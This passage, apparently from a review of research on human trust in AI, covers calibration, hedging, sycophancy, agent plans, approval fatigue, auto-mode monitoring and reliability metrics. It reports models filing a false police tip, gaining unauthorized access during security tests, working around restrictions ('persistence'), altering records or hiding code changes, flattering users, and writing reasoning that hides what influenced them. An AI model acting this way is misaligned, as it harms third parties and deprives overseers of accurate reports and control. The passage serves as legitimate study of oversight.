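*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimates of a model's accuracy with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Users don't normally see this probability. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability of the letter the model chose. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true."

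In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct:

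calibration error = Σ (*nₖ* / *N*) × |*confidenceₖ* − *accuracyₖ*|

Here *nₖ* is the number of answers in band *k* and *N* is the total. The **calibration gap** is the difference between the error in people's estimates and the error in the model's internal confidence.

The **discrimination gap** is the difference between how well people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones and how well the model's internal confidence does. To measure it, the researchers took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often confidence was higher for the right one. Guessing would give 50 percent. As with Lee and See's resolution, a person's confidence can be right on average and still score badly.

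| Model | Right answer ranked higher by internal confidence | Right answer ranked higher by people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

People's estimates were also much less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was about 29 percentage points, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

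Participants overestimated the models' accuracy partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. Models answer everyday questions correctly more often, so the same estimates would be closer to the truth for those questions. It is harder to explain in this way why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since they saw plenty of wrong answers.

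In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations for another 179 people. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the right answer higher 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none.

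The replies also varied in how sure they sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure," and people's confidence rose with each step. The wording did not depend on the model's internal confidence, so the two often disagreed. To estimate the effect of matching them, the researchers reanalyzed only the cases where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. Both gaps were smaller than with the models' usual explanations. This was a simulation, and people who regularly used a model with matched wording might respond differently.

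Matching the wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because they could recognize a doubtful answer but had no way to find a better one. Participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more certain than a model's internal confidence warrants. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after producing an answer, so the most likely continuation is an argument for that answer. If the first reason is correct, then besides the problem of hidden errors, training may favor whatever makes an answer convincing, even when it has nothing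 to do with accuracy.

People can be overconfident even when they have material to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people used retrieved passages, a model's explanations or both to judge whether claims were true. When their judgments were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Hedges and confident wording

People who can look things up may get more out of a warning. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me." For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems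 like." These were the estimated averages:

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct, all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

The figures for agreement without AI show how often people reached the same answer on their own. People did better without the AI than with its unhedged answers, probably because they searched more. About 93 percent of answers given without the AI drew on an internet search, compared with 19 percent in the group that saw unhedged answers. A more accurate AI would not have hurt people's results in this way. But people who already have an answer have less reason to look for another, so they have fewer chances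 to discover that theirs is wrong.

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more questions correctly. In an analysis not planned in advance, the gain came on questions the AI had got wrong. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to check. People who saw them reported searching the internet for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others.

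Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People who saw them more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question, while those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's own limits (21 percent, compared with 7 percent).

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Their average willingness was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for unhedged answers. Beliefs about the system's ability and honesty hardly differed between the two versions. As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people were less keen on the version that helped them do better.

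Wording matters even more when people have nothing else to judge by. In *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game where they saw a question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's," but never the answer. They could rely on the AI and win or lose points, or choose to look up the answer later for no points. The phrases came from nine models, all now old, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of Llama 2.

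In an experiment with questions on five topics, people relied on 83 to 90 percent of replies with confident phrases, 50 to 60 percent of those with moderate phrases such as "I believe it's," and 6 to 15 percent of those with doubtful phrases such as "It could be." Wording probably has a smaller effect in ordinary use, where people can also judge the answer itself.

The effect of a phrase also depended on its context. People relied on moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when the AI otherwise sounded doubtful than when it sounded confident. They relied on the same kinds of phrases more for mathematics than for law, philosophy or religion, perhaps because they think computers are good at calculation.

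Friendly greetings changed people's opinions of the AI much more than how much they relied on it. When some replies began with greetings such as "I'm happy to help!", ratings of the AI's warmth rose by 33 percent and ratings of its competence by 8 percent, but reliance rose by less than 2 percent. People who thought the greetings made the AI more competent relied on it considerably more, but that is only a correlation.

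These results make it harder to say whether a hedge counts as transparency. Hedges give people information about a model's uncertainty if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Otherwise, hedging is just a matter of tone, which belongs with a robot's attributes. Earlier research cited by Kim and colleagues found that models' expressions of confidence were poorly calibrated. A user can't tell from a single answer whether a hedge reflects a higher chance of error.

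### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A language model usually supports its answer with reasons or facts. Unlike the bar charts and highlighted words in the earlier experiments, these explanations are meant to show that the answer is right and don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of such explanations and of links to sources.

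Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared its answers and explanations in mid-2024 using ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and took the sources from the search engine Perplexity. Half of the answers were wrong. People accepted the answers this often:

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
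|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. When there were no sources, people gave nearly the same rating for how well a reply justified its answer, whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51).

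These ratings are good evidence that a wrong answer can look like a right one, but the researchers had helped the wrong answers look right by asking ChatGPT to explain why each one was correct. They thought the results resembled the replies it gave to the plain questions.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones.

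This supports the idea that people rely on a model less when they can see its errors. It is not a clean test, because the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. People still accepted about seven in ten of the answers that contradicted themselves. Readers can miss even an obvious contradiction if they don't compare the two sentences.

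In the earlier experiments with tweets and speed dates, people also responded to a simple model's performance when they could judge it. Sources can make a language model's answers easier to judge, but only if people open them. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who were offered sources but did not open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway. Some participants said that simply having sources made an answer more credible. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that false or irrelevant ones could make people trust wrong answers more.

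Whether to provide explanations, sources or both depends on how often the model is right. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, the formula for joint accuracy gives these results:

| What came with the answer | Joint accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Joint accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 53% | 69% |
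| An explanation and sources | 52% | 74% |

Sources alone do best with the poor model because they lead people to reject more wrong answers. With the better model, people lose more by rejecting right answers. They would do best by accepting every answer, which would make them right 90 percent of the time. In practice, rejection rates would probably change as people got used to a better model.

### Answers that flatter the user

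People often ask language models personal questions that have no agreed answer to check against, such as whether they were wrong in an argument with a friend. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model tells people what they want to hear.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, endorsed what users had done. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the community had decided the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases on average.

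The researchers then ran two experiments with GPT-4o. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with the model in a live chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified in some chats, and as unreasonable and unjustified in the others.

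People who received the flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the AI more. Performance trust, meaning confidence that the AI is capable and dependable, was 6 percent higher with flattery in the first experiment and 8 percent higher in the second. Moral trust, meaning the belief that it is honest and well-meaning, was 6 and 9 percent higher. People's willingness to use the AI again for similar questions was 13 percent higher in both experiments.

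The live experiment had no neutral version of the model, so it can't separate the effect of flattery from that of constant criticism. Some participants may also have been in the right, in which case the flattering model gave them better advice. The first experiment partly avoids this problem because the Reddit community had judged each user to be in the wrong.

The size of this effect does not show that attributes matter more for language models than for robots. The interval that Cheng and colleagues report for performance trust in the live chats implies a *d* of about 0.3. In the 2011 meta-analysis, a robot's attributes hardly correlated with trust, but the average effect in experiments on those attributes was larger, at 0.47.

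Users rated the flattering AI as more capable and reliable without any evidence that its advice was better. Some called it "objective" and "fair," and people who talked to the flattering model mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the critical one. They may have reasoned that an adviser who agrees with them must have good judgment. If so, they cared about performance but judged it by whether the AI agreed with them, and performance would look important in a questionnaire even though the flattery was what had changed.

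Flattery also creates a poor incentive for developers. If they train a model on users' ratings, and users prefer answers that agree with them, the model may become both more flattering and more trusted, whereas a robot that drops things can't win its user's trust so easily.

### Caution among people who have noticed errors

Outside experiments, people use the same model for months and discover some of its mistakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025 about their experience with ChatGPT and its "hallucinations," or plausible but false output. They concluded that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation rather than distrust language models altogether.

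Of the 187 participants who used language models, 68 percent said they had come across hallucinations. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49 percent said it had not changed, 20 percent said it had fallen slightly and 31 percent said it had fallen considerably. Some said they were more careful when more was at stake. One said they trusted the information completely when errors were acceptable, but only 70 to 80 percent when it had to be correct.

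This is evidence against the view that people trust whatever sounds convincing. It also fits the visibility argument, since most of these people had seen errors for themselves. Some lost trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that it made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them.

The survey is weaker evidence that people's trust is well calibrated. Only 11 percent described adjusting their trust to the situation, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone did so. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. It is sensible to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm, but people cannot tell which answers are wrong from the stakes alone.

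People can also adjust only to errors they discover. Another 14 percent of the users were not sure whether they had encountered a hallucination. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Among those who had encountered hallucinations, 58 percent said they recognized them mainly by the poor quality of the content, a sign that a well-written false answer lacks.

The participants in these studies all judged output from models that are now at least two years old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like the ones in the studies, so high trust in them is more often justified. But their users get less practice at spotting errors, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to see. If a model is wrong 2 percent of the time, a user who asks it ten questions a day will get about four wrong answers every 20 days. A user who notices a quarter of the errors will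 catch one of those and miss the other three.

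## What does trust rest on when a language model acts on its own?

A person can read a language model's answer and ignore it, but an agent may have already sent the email, moved the money or deleted the files before anyone reads what it wrote. An early mistake can spoil all the steps that follow, and the agent's actions can affect people who never chose to use it. The user often learns the result only from the agent's own report, so a failure can be even harder to see than a wrong answer.

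One failure of this kind went unreported for weeks in 2026. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the site gave no description. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms.

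Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

The model invented a task for the page and completed it, so the run was a success if judged by the task alone. Someone who checked only whether the agent had finished would have had more reason to trust it. The people at risk, detectives and a victim's family, had no part in deciding whether to rely on the agent.

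Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, which is reassuring about those cases but leaves unknown how many others went undetected.

### Plans that look right

Users can catch an agent's mistakes early by checking a plan it writes before acting. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. The agent handled six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. It wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into an action.

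The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and some could only watch. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the way the agent had carried it out. The plans for three tasks had flaws.

These are the results for the 63 people who could only watch:

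| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

People could hardly tell the good plans from the bad ones. In the two groups who could not edit the plans, trust averaged about 87 percent for both flawed and correct plans. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible, with a clear structure and most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

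The currency task is the best example. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into a single step and the agent could take only one action per step, so it never made the second. Of the people who could only watch the agent work, 52 percent still trusted the outcome afterward, even though a transaction was missing. Seeing the actions did help, since 89 percent had trusted the plan.

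In the other tasks, the quality of the plan did not reliably predict the outcome. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The credit card plan was flawed, so trusting it counted as a mistake, even though the agent usually paid the bill correctly. Trusting the Japan plan counted as calibrated because the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. Across all groups, the agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a good plan, mostly because it filled in a detail wrongly or could not produce a valid action.

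Letting people take part did not solve these problems. Of those who could edit the currency plan, only 10 to 13 percent ended up with both transactions. Control over each action helped more with the trip to Japan, raising success from about 5 percent to over 20 percent. But editing made the alarm plan worse, and success on that task fell from about 92 to 78 percent.

Across the six tasks, the agent got 54 percent right on its own and 56 percent right when people took part in both stages, not a significant difference. Taking part also did not significantly change people's trust ratings or improve their calibration, but it took more mental effort and made them less confident.

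People who were generally ready to trust automation were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had done the job properly (r = −0.17). In the 1993 experiment on complacency, by contrast, the more complacent participants detected more failures. Those participants monitored one system over time, while He and colleagues' agent did six unrelated tasks, which gave people less chance to learn its weaknesses.

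The experiment can't show whether people are more careful when more is at stake, because the three riskier tasks were also the ones with flawed plans. Participants also had little to lose, since the bank accounts were simulated and each good plan or correct result earned a bonus of five pence. Someone exchanging their own money would probably read the plan more closely, but they would still have to realize that one step could not include two transactions.

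### Approving less and interrupting more

Developers who use coding agents have their own projects at stake. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent when they wanted to.

According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

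The time the agent worked on its own grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released a better model. This suggests that people trusted it more as they saw it succeed, as the robot research would predict. But The Decoder notes that users were also setting more ambitious tasks and that the product was improving. Anthropic adds that some people may have changed the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product.

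Experienced users may have come to overtrust the agent, or they may have found a better way to supervise it. Someone who checks every action before it happens has no need to interrupt. If experienced users instead let the agent run but still watch for trouble, we would expect them to interrupt more often.

However, the interruption rate is weaker evidence of attention than it seems. Suppose a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 20. If the new user interrupts 5 percent of turns, that is one interruption per 200 actions. If the experienced user interrupts 9 percent, that is one per 222, so the experienced user would interrupt slightly less often per action. People also interrupt for other reasons, such as changing their minds, and they can't interrupt over a mistake they haven't noticed. Users who had bad experiences early on may have quit long before 750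 sessions, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group.

Still, automatic approval is a step backward only if approving each action was a good safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99 percent of commands if one in a hundred were dangerous.

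A better test is how often people approve a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. Counting dangerous commands as the wrong outputs, the overreliance rate was about 86 percent. People refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more requests.

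The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so a mistake could not damage their own projects. Developers with a real database to lose might be more careful. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its alternative worked better. Even so, the testers refused actions so rarely that it is hard to argue that people lose much protection when they stop approving each one.

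The alternative is auto mode, in which a separate automatic check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with paid testers because Anthropic did not randomly assign people to either mode and used a model to grade the harm, but unlike the experiment, it comes from real work.

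In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Using automatic approval is now weaker evidence of trust, because users may just have kept the default. Those who do rely on auto mode also rely on its automatic check, whose decisions they mostly don't see.

For work that is easy to undo, such as editing files with saved earlier versions, watching an agent and interrupting it when needed seems a better use of people's attention than approving every command. Interruption is a poor safeguard for irreversible actions. For example, stopping Claude Haiku 4.5 a second after it sent the police a tip would not have undone it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

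The Claude Code figures can't show whether experienced users overtrust the agent. To find out, we would need to count the harmful actions that new and experienced users let through, including the ones they never noticed.

Users seem to give plans more attention than single commands. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take an action. Reading one plan takes less effort than reading fifty commands, and a developer usually knows what they want from their own project. Participants in the study by He and colleagues rejected far fewer plans, but they were checking tasks that researchers had chosen. A developer may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent rejection rate does not show that developers would have spotted the flaw in the currency plan.

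### What an agent's records show

Someone who no longer approves each action depends on the records an agent leaves. These are the agent's forms of transparency, and each gives a different view of its work:

| Record | What it can show | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent is set to take | What happens when it takes them |
| Action log | The commands it ran and the responses it got | Why it ran them, and effects elsewhere |
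| Visible reasoning | Considerations the model wrote down as it worked | Influences it did not write down |
| Final summary | The result as the agent reports it | Anything the agent omitted or got wrong |

A log of actions is the closest thing to a full account of what an agent did, but it may be far too long to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic reported these incidents in July 2026. But the search had missed some of the relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident in them, from January.

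The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 years of full-time work. In practice, people have to trust another AI system to read the logs, and they may have no better way to judge that system than they have to judge the agent.

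Even a complete log can be hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know the circumstances. In those tests, the evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the real internet. Someone who read every command in the log and believed the instructions could have mistaken the break-ins for a harmless exercise.

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and users can sometimes read them. This visible reasoning might explain why an agent took an action, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what influenced the output.

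Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what led to its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a built-in bias, such as a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but they hardly ever mentioned the bias in their written reasoning and instead justified the wrong answer on other grounds.

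Those models predate the ones trained specifically to reason at length. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

At such rates, reasoning that mentions nothing suspicious is only weak reassurance. Suppose an improper influence affects 10 of every 100 runs, and the model mentions it in a quarter of those 10. On average, 97.5 runs will contain no mention, and the influence will have affected 7.5 of them. A user who finds nothing wrong in the reasoning should therefore lower their estimate of the risk only from 10 percent to 7.7 percent. A user who does find a mention of the influence has learned something important.

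A model's written reasoning may be more informative on the long tasks that people give to agents. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a complicated task to do it. The evaluation group METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints that took work to apply, and the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used them. These findings concern models from 2025, and different training could make reasoning more or less faithful.

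The final summary is the shortest record and the one people are most likely to read. Anthropic has described test cases in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program's code, so users can't assume that an agent's account is complete. An accurate summary can also mislead. An agent that followed the flawed currency plan could correctly report completing every step while the user was still missing a transaction.

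A record that the agent did not write is often a better check. The user could find the missing transaction on a bank statement, and a developer can run a program to see whether it works. Such checks are easy, but they cover only what they are designed to test. Running the program would not show whether the agent also sent a form to a stranger along the way. In Philadelphia, the only independent record was on the police's own website.

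### Staying within permission

An agent can do what the user asked in a way the user would never have allowed. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If it had gone through, the user would have had the access they wanted and might not have noticed that the role allowed far more than they had asked for.

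The UK's AI Security Institute saw more serious overstepping when it tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

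Anthropic calls most of the behavior in its October report "persistence," meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence can make an agent more useful, since a model that gave up at every obstacle would finish fewer tasks. Users who judge agents only by how much they get done may come to trust the ones that overstep the most.

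Everett and colleagues argue that people's trust in AI depends on whether a system seems ethical and sincere, as well as on how well it performs. A system can be capable but deceptive, or well-meaning but unreliable. People strongly distrust autonomous weapons, for example, largely because they see them as less moral than human soldiers, even though the weapons could be more efficient.

Staying within permission is partly a matter of performance and partly a moral matter. In Lee and See's terms, it also concerns the system's purpose. An agent may overstep because it misread an instruction, which is a performance failure. It may also recognize a limit and go around it, which people are more likely to see as a moral failure. The user may not be able to tell which happened, especially if the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the limit.

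How much trust depends on performance or morality seems to vary with the system. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust more strongly for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. They also describe a study of 20 AI systems in which the stronger indicator of trust was performance for Google Maps and morality for autonomous killer drones. An agent that converts files may be more like Google Maps, while one that can spend money or contact strangers raises more moral questions.

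But people may not object to every breach. Everett and colleagues report that people are less likely to see an AI as immoral or unjust when its unfair decision benefits them. One of the unintended actions Anthropic found was working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. A user who got the data for free might trust the agent more afterward, but the website's owner would not.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, provide the broadest evidence on how people respond to AI that acts. Their meta-analysis pooled 287 effect sizes from experiments with about 119,000 people, all comparing responses to an AI with responses to a human doing the same task. On average, people accepted the AI slightly less (*d* = −0.15). The researchers then estimated how much each feature of the AI changed that difference, holding the other features constant:

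| Feature of the AI | Change in acceptance (*d*) | *p* | Effect sizes with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see it as more capable than humans | +0.48 | below 0.001 | 21 |
| It acts instead of advising | −0.34 | below 0.001 | 153 |
| Users can see what data it uses | +0.14 | 0.06 | 76 |
| Users can see how it works | −0.26 | 0.17 | 7 |
| It has a low error rate | −0.08 | 0.28 | 78 |

People were less willing to accept an AI that carried out decisions itself than one that only gave advice. They were more willing to accept an AI they saw as more capable than a human, and this effect was larger, so they might still prefer a very capable agent to an ordinary adviser. Li and colleagues suggest that people dislike losing control to an AI and feel that it threatens their sense of competence. Limits on what an agent may do could ease the worry about losing control, but the analysis did not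 test this.

Performance seems to matter more than transparency in these results, but the evidence is inconclusive. The estimate for seeing how an AI works comes from only seven effect sizes, too few to rule out a benefit or a harm. Low error, which is as much a part of performance as capability, also made no detectable difference. People were more accepting of the AI when they believed it was better than a human, but that belief is closer to perceived ability than to a record of success.

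Acceptance also differs from trust. Li and colleagues' measure of acceptance combined favorable attitudes with the decision to start using an AI, and all but seven of the effect sizes came from hypothetical scenarios. The Claude Code data come from people who had already chosen an agent and used it many times. People may be reluctant to let an AI act for them at first and become more willing as it succeeds, which would reconcile the two sets of findings.

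Neither review shows how much trust people lose when an agent exceeds its limits. Researchers could test this by giving people agents that finish the same share of tasks but differ in whether they stay within them. Some participants would learn about a breach only from a log, others from a message, and others not at all. The researchers would also need to vary who gains and who is harmed, since a user might object to an agent that overspends their money but overlook one that avoids paying someone else.

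## Why does trust go wrong when a system is capable but not equally reliable?

Even an agent that never oversteps its permission may complete a task today and fail at it tomorrow. Someone who has watched it succeed knows it can do the task. To decide whether to stop checking its work, they also need to know how reliable it is, and they can't learn that from a handful of successes. Robots pose the same problem, but most repeat a few jobs. An agent may draft a contract, repair a program and book a flight in one morning, so its user sees little of each kind of work.

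### Counting successes

The usual measure of an agent is its average success rate, the share of all its runs on a set of tasks that succeed. Researchers who run each task several times can calculate two more figures:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all *k* runs succeed.

Pass@k suits jobs such as writing a program, where a developer can generate several versions, test them and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where every customer who makes the same request should get the right result.

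Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 percent of its runs, and the runs are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1⁸, or nearly 100 percent, while its chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. If eight customers made the same request, the agent would probably fail at least one of them.

Agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^8, depending on how their failures are spread across tasks:

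| Agent | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half of the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | nearly 100% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, and never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The agent in the bottom row is the easiest to trust correctly, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it. A user of the agent in the top row can't learn this from experience, because that agent may fail at any task.

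In τ-bench, an agent serves a customer played by another language model. The agent can look up and change records, and must follow the company's written policy. Afterward, a program compares the database with the one correct result. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 percent of runs on retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight of eight runs, was about 25 percent.

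That is still far better than the pass^8 of about 2 percent (0.61⁸) that GPT-4o would have had if its chance of success were the same on every task. It must have completed some tasks almost every time and others much less often, so a shop that knew which were which could have given it the ones it completed reliably.

### Reliability has improved more slowly than capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models are more reliable as well as more capable, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 26 airline requests from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests how well a general assistant browses the web, handles files and reasons in several steps. The airline set was small because other researchers had found errors in 24 of its original 50 tasks.

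The researchers measured four aspects of reliability:

| Aspect | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low in all models, and small models often equaled or beat large ones |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, made tools fail at random and changed data formats | Most models coped well with failing tools and new formats, but some did much worse when the wording changed |
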